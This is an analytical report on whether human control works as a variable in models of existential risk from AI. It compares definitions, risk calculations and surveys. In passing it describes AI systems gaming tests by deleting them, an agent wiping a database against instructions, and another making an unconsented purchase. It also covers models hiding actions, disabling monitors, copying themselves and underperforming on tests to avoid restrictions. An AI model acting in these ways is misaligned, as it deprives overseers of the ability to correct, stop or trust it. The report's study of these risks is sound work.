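# Whether Human Control Is a Sound Variable in Models of Existential Risk from AI

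## What control means and what a model parameter must do

Researchers who study existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Many of them model the risk as a chain of events leading from today's AI systems to that outcome, usually with a probability for each step. A great many of these models include human control. In the simplest version, people build AI systems far more capable than themselves, lose the ability to direct or stop them, and catastrophe follows. The overall estimate then depends heavily on the probability that people lose that ability.

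Researchers disagree about whether to rely so heavily on that step. Some think loss of control is the main danger, and some think nobody could keep control of a sufficiently advanced system. Others expect law, contracts and monitoring to manage AI much as they manage people and companies. Some worry more about what people will do with AI that obeys them, and some think control is the wrong thing to model. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount is about what words mean.

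An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world in which people survive but can never again decide anything important would count, and one could describe that world either as a loss of control or as the catastrophe itself. A *threat model* is an account of how harm would come about, including the source, the steps and the outcome. A crude example is "A criminal group uses an AI system to design a virus, releases it, and millions die."

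### Control and alignment

*Control* is the ability of people to direct, correct or stop an AI system reliably. It is a relation between people and a machine, so the same system can be easy to control in one place and hard to control in another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, names three features of a system's surroundings that affect how well people can control it: how critical the processes it is involved in are, what resources it can reach, and what permissions it has. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to set up new machines or copy itself elsewhere that a customer service chatbot lacks. *Controllability* is the degree to which given people can control a given system in given circumstances, and a figure for it is incomplete unless it specifies both the people and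 the circumstances.

Other writers make different distinctions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticizes earlier work for failing to separate control from oversight, a broader term for supervising a system, whether or not the supervisor acts on it.

*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues the objectives a stated party intends it to pursue. The definition needs a stated party because different parties can have conflicting intentions. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned when its behavior goes against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A video app that keeps teenagers awake could be aligned with the company that owns it but misaligned with the teenagers.

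Alignment concerns what the system aims at, and control concerns what people can do about it. The two are easily confused, partly because some researchers call alignment "the control problem". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, mentions that usage but distinguishes alignment research, which tries to give AI human values, from control research, which tries to keep unaligned systems in check.

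People can control a misaligned system. Suppose a company's coding agent has learned in training to make software tests pass by any means, including deleting the tests, which is not what the company wants. If the agent works on a copy of the code, cannot reach the internet, and has an engineer reading every change, the engineer can still reject its work, retrain it or switch it off. At least in principle, a system could also pursue exactly the objectives its developer gave it and yet be outside the developer's control, because it resists every attempt to revise them. The developer would discover this only after changing its mind about the objectives.

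Alignment can also produce control. If a system's objectives include doing what its developer currently wants, and accepting correction and shutdown, the developer can direct it with little need for restriction and monitoring, which are another route to control. Alignment of this kind gives control only to that developer; users and governments may have none. A model that multiplies the probability of misalignment by the overall probability of losing control, as if the two were independent, gives the wrong result, because misalignment is one of the main reasons people would lose control.

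### Two official definitions of loss of control

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four specified risks that signatories must assess. It defines loss of control as the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, but the EU's rules on AI models became legally enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

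The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much stricter definition, under which people have lost control only when at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

Stix and colleagues discuss a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. On a literal reading of the Code, the users had lost control because they could not reliably direct the agent. On the Safety Report's definition they had not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues argue that the Code's drafters cannot have meant to cover such a case, because under the Code a risk is "systemic" only if it has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. They are probably right about the Code, but their reading creates a problem for modelling,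 because whether anyone lost control then depends partly on the size of the damage.

The definitions also differ on who must have lost control. If thieves copy a model and run it for their own ends, the developer can no longer direct or stop that copy, but the thieves can. Under the phrase "anyone's control", this case doesn't count as loss of control, while the Code refers to humans in general and leaves the question open. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) redefines control as the ability to set and achieve goals, and notes that one group of people may be in control of a situation in which another group has lost it.

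The Safety Report's 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether cases of extremely costly recovery counted. The 2026 wording includes them. Gruetzemacher's scheme separates these cases from those where recovery is impossible. Extremely costly cases call for plans to contain the system and remove the threat. In impossible cases, the only useful work is done beforehand, such as hardening infrastructure with rapid shutdown switches at power facilities that only people on site can operate. Enough of this work could move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly", so a definition based on recovery depends partly on power grids and emergency planning as well as on the AI.

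A bill introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control more broadly than the Code does, and includes an AI system acting contrary to its instructions. Under a literal reading, this has already happened, so its probability is 100 percent. Experts disagree deeply about the probability under the Safety Report's definition. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could therefore put the chance of "loss of control" at 100 percent and 1 percent because they define it differently.

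### Active and passive loss

People can lose control of a machine because it works against them or because they give control away. In *active* loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this behavior may be unintended or deliberately designed. A system might hide what it is doing, disable a monitor, or copy itself to a server its owners cannot reach. According to Bengio and colleagues, the system needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

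In *passive* loss of control, the AI does not resist. People hand important decisions to AI because their competitors are doing it or because they trust the results, and the decisions become so complex or opaque that effective oversight is no longer practical. A hypothetical port lets an AI system assign berths, then schedule the cranes, then negotiate with shipping lines. Ten years later, the staff who could do these jobs by hand have retired. A manager could still switch the system off, but the ships would stop moving, so the port will probably never do it. And because nobody there can tell whether the latest contract was a good one, the port can no longer correct the system.

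Evidence about one kind of loss of control may be of little use in judging the other. Bengio and colleagues confine their section on loss of control to the active kind and discuss some of the passive kind under risks to human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* has an even narrower scope, covering only *power-seeking* AI, meaning systems that gain resources, influence or protection from interference because these help with almost any goal. It excludes systems that are merely unpredictable.

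Some incidents also don't fit neatly into either kind. Gruetzemacher divides incidents into adversarial and accidental. His accidental group includes over-dependence like the port's, but also large numbers of AI systems interacting faster than people can intervene. In that case, no system has to be opposing oversight, and the people involved may have believed they still had it. He prescribes a planned series of escalating measures against an adversary that adapts, and automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock markets, for accidents. A single probability of losing control would combine events with different causes and remedies.

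### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues, who work at the safety organization Apollo Research, tried to bring order by grading outcomes. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They graded these by *severity*, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. The result is a scale with three degrees:

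- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here, as does a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without the user's consent. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
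- *Strict loss of control* covers harm that is maximal and permanent, above all human extinction. The other four fall here.

Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold they took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. All 12 scenarios are well above it, ranging from roughly $30 billion to $550 trillion.

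This vocabulary is helpful, but it is weaker as a measure of control. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so severity and persistence cannot vary independently on their graph. They acknowledge this limitation and invite better methods. Their definition of persistence also includes the difficulty of halting the harmful process as well as the AI. If an AI system helped to release an engineered virus, its operators might shut the system down within an hour while the epidemic ran for years. The event would score high on persistence even though the operators had quickly regained control of the AI.

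The top of the scale has a more basic problem because Stix and colleagues define strict loss of control by its result, existential catastrophe. The claim that strict loss leads to existential catastrophe is therefore true by definition and predicts nothing. Gruetzemacher separates loss of control from catastrophe, writing that scenarios in which people can never regain control will vary in severity and will not always end in extinction or catastrophe.

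### Five tests for a parameter

A *parameter* is a quantity in a model whose value someone estimates and feeds in, and which changes the model's output. The five tests below are this report's own, and no standards body has issued them. A sound parameter meets these conditions:

1. It has a definition clear enough that two people looking at the same case would agree on how it applies.
2. People can estimate it from evidence and say roughly how wrong the estimate might be.
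3. It is distinct from the outcome it predicts.
4. It affects that outcome, so that changing its value while everything else stays fixed changes the probability of catastrophe.
5. Its value does not hide several quantities that move separately.

The third condition keeps a model from assuming the result it is meant to calculate. Let P(L) be the probability that people lose control and P(X | L) the probability of catastrophe if they do. Loss of control then contributes P(L) × P(X | L) to the total risk. If the definition of L already includes the catastrophe, P(X | L) equals 1 and the contribution is just P(L), so the analyst would have to know the contribution before calculating it.

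The fifth condition guards against misleading averages. Suppose that stopping a dangerous system requires noticing the danger and acting in time. One company notices 90 percent of dangers but acts in time on only 10 percent of those. Another notices 50 percent and acts in time on half of those. Averaging the two rates gives both companies a score of 0.5, but the first stops 9 percent of dangers (0.9 × 0.1) and the second stops 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). A model with 0.5 as its input gives the same answer for both, although the second stops dangers nearly three times as often.

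### A precedent from car safety

Control can work as a rating, and in the car industry it does. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. For each hazardous event, engineers assign three classes:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often a car is in the situation where the fault would matter. E2 means less than 1 percent of operating time, E3 means 1 to 10 percent, and E4 means more than 10 percent.
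- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3. In C1, at least 99 percent of drivers or other people involved can avoid the harm. In C2, between 90 and 99 percent can. In C3, fewer than 90 percent can.

The standard then converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). It labels hazards that ordinary quality management can handle QM instead. The levels for the worst injuries, S3, are as follows.

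| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

A fault that could kill people, in a situation that fills more than a tenth of driving time, falls in the bottom row (S3 and E4). If 99 percent of drivers would cope, the fault gets level B. At 95 percent it gets C, and at 80 percent it gets D. The road and the possible injuries are the same in all three cases, so the difference in level comes only from how likely the driver is to cope. Level D also costs more money to meet than level C because its target for random hardware failures is ten times stricter, at fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation.

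The table sets the level by the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Adding the classes is roughly equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them, because a step up in exposure class means something like ten times as much time in the risky situation, and a step up in controllability class means something like ten times as many drivers who fail.

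Controllability in this narrow sense does fairly well on the five tests. It is defined as a share of drivers, and engineers can estimate it by putting people in a simulator and counting how many avoid the crash. If only 85 percent of drivers could cope with a fault, a run of twenty drivers would all succeed about 4 percent of the time (0.85 to the power of 20), so a clean run is decent evidence that the true share is higher. Demonstrating 99 percent in the same way would take about 300 drivers, so engineers may have to rely on judgment instead. Severity is rated separately, so the controllability class does not include the size of the injury, and the class plainly changes the result. Avoiding the crash depends on two hidden quantities, noticing the fault and reacting to it, but a count of drivers who succeed captures both without any averaging.

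All this depends on three convenient facts about driving. There are millions of drivers, and they are similar enough that a sample can represent the rest. Similar faults recur, so accident records can show that a class was too generous. And the car does not change its behavior according to how its driver reacts to a fault.

Advanced AI meets the first two conditions only for mild failures. Millions of people use the same few models and small failures are common, so something like a controllability class for deviations might well work. For catastrophic failures, the "drivers" are a handful of developers and governments, each with its own systems and procedures, so the share who would cope is hardly a meaningful statistic. Catastrophic failures also don't repeat. No strict loss of control is on record, and nobody would be left to record one after it happened.

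The third condition is the hardest to replace. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional hazard analysis has worked best for systems that do not learn, adapt or develop new capabilities, and whose failures trace back to broken components. AI may violate many of these conditions, and it can cause harm even when every component works as intended. They propose examining the whole structure of controllers, sensors and feedback instead of looking for a broken part, but they leave open whether this method extends to AI at or above human level.

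Adaptation also makes simulator tests less reliable. An engineer could not assign a controllability class to a car whose brakes behaved differently in the simulator, and AI models can behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment.

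## How risk calculations represent human control

The car standard lists controllability in a separate column, so an engineer can change the class and see how the rating changes. Varying control is seldom as easy in calculations of existential risk from AI. Some include control only in the wording of the question, while others spread it across several steps under different names.

### The Future Fund's question

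In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, assigned probabilities to its beliefs about AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The fund estimated that if someone develops AGI by 2070, there is a 15 percent chance that humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its potential "due to loss of control of AGI".

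That figure combines the chance of losing control with the chance that catastrophe follows. It would be correct if people had a 15 percent chance of losing control and catastrophe always followed, or if they had a 60 percent chance of losing control and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe afterwards (0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15). Two people could therefore agree on the 15 percent but disagree about whether to plan for recovery. If nobody ever recovers, such planning is useless. If three in four losses of control end without catastrophe, recovery is possible, and better planning might prevent catastrophe in many of the rest.

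*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an essay written in reply to the fund, raises a different objection. It argues that people will get powerful AI before AGI and some will use it to do harm on purpose, so the 15 percent estimate leaves out the chance that humanity doesn't survive this earlier period. A comment defending the essay put the true risk from misaligned AGI at well below 5 percent. The earlier danger alone would lower the estimate from 15 percent to 5 only if humanity had a one in three chance of surviving it. The comment also relied on some indirect effects, such as a moratorium on AI research after a bad attack.

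Another commenter replied that misuse can pre-empt a later loss of control only if it is itself an existential catastrophe, and doubted that weaker AI could cause one. This seems right, and it makes the one-in-three figure look very pessimistic. But the essay found a gap in the fund's question, which leaves out any catastrophe that people cause with AI that obeys them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

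Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the risk into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He focused on AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy or scientific research. The table calls these "strategic systems".

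| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
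| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The word "control" is in none of the premises, although Carlsmith describes his worry as permanent disempowerment by AI systems "we've lost control over". Human control affects at least three of the probabilities:

- Premise 3 looks like a premise about alignment. But Carlsmith's test is whether a system would seek power in the situations it will actually meet, and that depends on monitoring and on limits to its capabilities as well as on its objectives. A system with bad objectives and a very good fence could pass.
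- Premise 4 could fail because smaller incidents come first and people respond to them. Carlsmith expects a good number of these warnings.
- Premise 5 depends on whether people can contain the damage. A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from the end of human power. Carlsmith can imagine AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure and people still managing to stop them, then passing laws and recalling products.

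Carlsmith's probability of loss of control depends on what counts as losing it. If people lose control once premise 4 comes true, the probability is 13.5 percent, with a 38 percent chance of catastrophe afterwards (0.40 × 0.95). If they lose it only when the disempowerment is permanent, the probability is 5.4 percent, with a 95 percent chance of catastrophe afterwards. The total risk is the same under both definitions, but the probability of losing control differs by a factor of 2.5.

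In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The note announcing this gives only the new total, and different changes to the premises could bring the estimate to about that level. A reader who thinks such systems are already here or on the way might set the first two premises to 100 percent, which gives 9.9 percent. Leaving those two unchanged and raising premises 3, 4 and 5 to 50, 81 and 50 percent gives 10.0 percent. The first change concerns only whether people will be able to build such systems and have strong reasons to, so someone could make it without becoming more pessimistic about human control.

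Carlsmith also lists ways the method can go wrong. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may give the later ones too low a probability. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the total further with each added premise. Six premises at 90 percent each give 53 percent, and ten give 35 percent. Finally, power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, for example if somebody built a strategic system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. For this last reason, he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

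The calculation also deliberately excludes misuse and disempowerment that people choose. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, provided that people do it knowingly. The hypothetical port that handed its decisions to AI one at a time is hard to classify, because its managers chose each step without choosing the overall result.

### Letting alignment arrive first

Carlsmith's premises set a deadline but don't specify when each step happens. Froolow, a modeller with experience in health economics, kept most of Carlsmith's steps and added timing. His model simulates which comes first, an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as an asteroid or a pandemic. Each stage takes an uncertain amount of time. Froolow took the inputs from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, ran the model thousands of times, and counted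 how often each outcome came first.

The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8 percent when the order of events was fixed. It fell by about a third, to 6.7 percent, when alignment and catastrophe could occur in any order, because in some runs another event, such as a solution to alignment, happened before the catastrophe.

The size of the reduction depends on the generous assumption that alignment arrives in a single step and cuts the risk to zero, which Froolow admits is probably unrealistic. If researchers have to solve the problem again for each new generation of AI, they have to finish first each time. Taking a third off Carlsmith's 5 percent would also be a mistake. His 40 percent for premise 3 already allows for 50 years being a long time to make progress, so the discount would count some of that progress twice.

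Froolow's general point holds despite these objections. Whether people keep control depends partly on whether safety research finishes before dangerous systems arrive, so the probability of losing control can change with the schedule even if the technology doesn't. A two-year delay in building the dangerous systems could lower that probability, but a model with one fixed probability can't show this.

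### Oversight as the last safeguard

In Carlsmith's calculation a catastrophe requires a series of things to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and assume that AI destroys humanity unless one of four safeguards works:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to do it.
- *Cultural plateau*: people ban the research that would make AI powerful enough.
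- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: extremely powerful AI with destructive goals exists, and people reliably detect and disable it.

Each safeguard has a probability of working if all the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives the probability of destruction. If every safeguard has a 50 percent chance of working, that probability is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. Cappelen and colleagues also calculate the risk for several imaginary people with different views. The last column below, added to their figures here, shows how far the risk falls if oversight becomes 10 percentage points more likely to work.

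| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction | Gain from better oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 1.25 points |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 3.6 points |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 5.3 points |
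| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 7.3 points |

The same improvement in oversight lowers the pessimist's risk estimate by 729 times as much as the strong optimist's. This holds even if they agree about how well people can detect and disable dangerous AI, because the optimist expects three other safeguards to make oversight unnecessary.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each safeguard between a 5 and a 25 percent chance of working. They put the risk at roughly 24 to 81 percent. The lower figure should be 32 percent for four safeguards (0.75 to the power of 4), since 24 percent is the result for five.

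Oversight is the closest this model comes to control, but it covers only detecting and disabling AI, and it matters only when AI is already powerful and hostile. An engineer who notices a bad habit in a coding agent and retrains it is also exercising control, but in this model that work would count as alignment, if it counted at all.

In Cappelen and colleagues' model, people can lose control completely and still count as survivors. Humanity fails to survive only if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct, or loses its autonomy, meaning that people can no longer make meaningful choices. This excludes "mere loss of control", in which AI systems hold political power but allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. If AI took over the world's governments and let people flourish, that would count as a success for the alignment safeguard. Carlsmith would very likely call the same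 future an existential catastrophe if it was unintended and permanent.

The two papers also cover different time frames, and comparing their totals without adjusting for this would be a serious mistake. Carlsmith stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years. If a safeguard has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure is about 5 percent over the 49 years between Carlsmith's report and 2070, and 63 percent over a thousand years.

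### What happens when a survey question mentions control

All of these calculations rely on human judgment for their inputs. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked each researcher one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

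| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

If people's inability to control advanced AI causes extinction, then AI advances have surely helped cause it. The question about control therefore covers a subset of the outcomes in the broader question, so its answer can't be more probable. Yet the researchers who were asked about control gave a median probability twice as high as the median for the broader question.

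The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 percent exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The means differ by only 3.2 percentage points, but that is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5 and 10 percent and means of 15.7 and 20.5 percent.

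No researcher saw both versions, so none gave inconsistent answers. A likely explanation is that naming a cause helps people imagine how an outcome could happen, which makes it feel more probable. Some researchers may also have read the control question as "If people can't control advanced AI, how likely is that to cause extinction?", which could reasonably have a higher answer. Some may have felt that they were being asked about one event rather than two, because a permanent inability to control AI that runs the world is already close to "permanent and severe disempowerment".

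Whatever the reason for the discrepancy, a modeller can't use both medians, because together they imply a negative probability. If AI has a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of causing it through loss of control, then its chance of causing catastrophe in any other way is minus 5 percent. The means also imply a negative probability, minus 3.2 percent.

Other differences in wording also affected the estimates. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100 percent among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was only 9 percent. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The paper also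 cites an experiment by other researchers on college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower if they first saw the odds of some other rare events.

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, defends its methods in an *FAQ*. It points out that the median was still 5 percent among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so worried activists can't have produced that result. This is a good argument that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but the answers still aren't precise enough to separate loss of control from everything else, and AI Impacts itself describes them as rough estimates.

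AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published the FAQ in October 2025. Two surveys from 2026 are newer, but neither can substitute for those results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the broad question for the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. The difference is hard to interpret because the audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced a great deal between the surveys.

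Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more useful because it avoids the word "control". The institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. People can count deaths without agreeing on who was in control. But the definition leaves out permanent disempowerment that kills nobody, and the estimates don't show how much of the risk comes from AI that people have lost control of.

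### Two routes to catastrophe

To find out how much of the risk comes from loss of control, a model needs to include the catastrophes that happen without it. With L for loss of control and X for existential catastrophe, as before, the total risk is:

P(X) = P(L) × P(X | L) + P(not L) × P(X | not L)

Here P(X | not L) is the probability of catastrophe if people keep control. The formula is true whatever L means, because people either lose control or they don't.

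Risk calculations should include catastrophe both with and without loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic, and compares it to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without causing the internet to collapse. It also says that catastrophe is possible without loss of control, for example through malicious use.

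Take some invented numbers. Suppose people have a 20 percent chance of losing control. Catastrophe follows half the time if they do and 5 percent of the time if they don't:

P(X) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14

Loss of control supplies 0.10 of the 0.14, or 71 percent of the risk. Now raise only the last input, from 5 percent to 15:

P(X) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22

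Loss of control now accounts for 45 percent of a total risk of 22 percent. Its share has fallen from more than half, even though nothing about losing control has changed. Anyone who says that loss of control is the main danger is therefore also making a claim about how safe the world would be with AI under control. Neither the Future Fund's question nor Carlsmith's premises include an estimate of the risk in that case.

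These shares are also larger than the proportion by which total risk would fall if loss of control became impossible. In the first example, the risk would fall from 14 percent to 5 percent, a reduction of 64 percent rather than 71, because the people who would have lost control would still face the other dangers. In the second example, it would fall from 22 percent to 15 percent, a reduction of only 32 percent. Lowering P(L) by one percentage point lowers the total risk by P(X | L) − P(X | not L) percentage points, so if those two probabilities were equal, keeping control would not change the risk.

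Even this assumes that the other inputs stay fixed. Suppose a government halves the chance of losing control, from 20 percent to 10, by putting all advanced AI in the hands of one agency. If this also doubles the chance of catastrophe under human control, from 5 percent to 10, the total risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, or 14 percent, the same as before. A modeller who entered only the change in P(L) would have predicted a fall to 9.5 percent.

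There is hardly any data on how much of the risk comes from loss of control. In Froolow's survey, respondents gave a 17.8 percent chance of catastrophe if AI is invented and a 9.7 percent chance of one caused by out-of-control AI, which puts loss of control at a little over half the total. This is weak evidence, because the respondents were all interested in AI risk and Froolow warns that some of the questions were ambiguous.

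The formula can't rescue a definition of L that already includes the catastrophe. If people count as having lost control only when they are permanently disempowered, P(X | L) is 1 by definition. In the first example, assume that every catastrophe following a loss of control includes permanent disempowerment. P(L) then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, P(X | L) rises from 0.5 to 1, and P(X | not L) falls slightly to 0.044, because "not L" now includes the cases where people lost control and recovered. The total is still 14 percent:

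P(X) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.044 = 0.14

The model still gives the right answer but is now much less useful. In the original version, a plan for regaining control could lower P(X | L) from 0.5 to 0.3, and the total would drop to 10 percent. In the new version, P(X | L) can't change, so the plan's whole benefit has to appear as a lower chance of losing control. A reader couldn't tell whether people had become better at preventing loss of control or at recovering from it. Carlsmith's last two premises come close to having the same problem. If premise 5 is true, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 5 percent, and that is the chance that the future under AI turns out well, not that people regain control.

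### What current methods can and cannot do

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in fields including AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. It focuses on catastrophic misuse and covers only some kinds of loss of control.

The methods work best for cyberattacks. Modellers can split an attack into steps and use past attacks to estimate how often each step succeeds. Then they ask experts how much an AI system with certain test scores would help, and run simulations to estimate a range for the yearly damage. The result shows which step limits attackers, and so where a defense would help most. Two models might give very different estimates of the total damage and still rank the possible defenses in the same order. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement can be more useful for decisions than an accurate total.

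Modellers of loss of control have much less to work with. No historical event is a close match. Cybersecurity researchers share a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, but nobody has produced an equivalent for AI systems escaping human control. The workshop participants worried that there are so many scenarios that a model will cover only a fraction of them, which means many current estimates may be lower bounds.

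Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 inputs has 45. Assuming independence could cause a large error when the inputs are control measures. Suppose a monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and the shutdown procedure fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 1 percent of the time. But if an AI system clever enough to fool the monitor is also clever enough to block the shutdown, both could fail 10 percent of the time.

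Most models also describe a single moment, but control is a process in which people watch a system and correct it, the system changes, and people adjust to the change. Bayesian networks, one of the two main methods that Jackson and colleagues compare, are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities attached. The standard kind can't contain a loop like this one. Modellers can get around this by drawing a separate copy of the diagram for each period, but then they need many more estimates, and they already lacked evidence for the original ones.

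No one can check the models against results either. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Modellers can still test parts of a model. They might run an experiment on how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's estimate, or vary each input to see which ones matter. Neither test would reveal that a model had left out an important route to catastrophe.

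Because experts are scarce and expensive, some modellers have started asking language models for estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system that the risk model is assessing. The problem is especially awkward for loss of control, because a misaligned AI system would have a reason to say that people can control it.

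Participants largely agreed that the field should use several models and compare them, as climate scientists do. Comparison helps only if the models have different errors. Froolow borrowed most of Carlsmith's steps, so agreement between their models would show very little. How accurate a model needs to be depends on its use. An estimate that is probably too low can still help a company choose between two safety measures, but a regulator deciding whether a system is too dangerous to release needs to know how high the risk could be, and nobody can yet supply that number for loss of control.

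## The case that loss of control is the main danger

Most people who consider loss of control the main danger from AI start from an argument about what a very capable system would do if its goals were wrong, and estimate probabilities afterwards. In terms of the formula above, they think that P(L) and P(X | L) are both high, and that the world would be much safer if people kept control.

### The argument

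Companies have a strong incentive to build AI systems that can take a goal and work out how to reach it, because such systems can replace paid workers. A language model does little of this on its own, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how developers turn one into an agent. The user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and reports the results so that the model can revise the plan. To plan well, the agent needs an accurate picture of the world, and a good enough picture will include the agent itself and the people who can switch it off.

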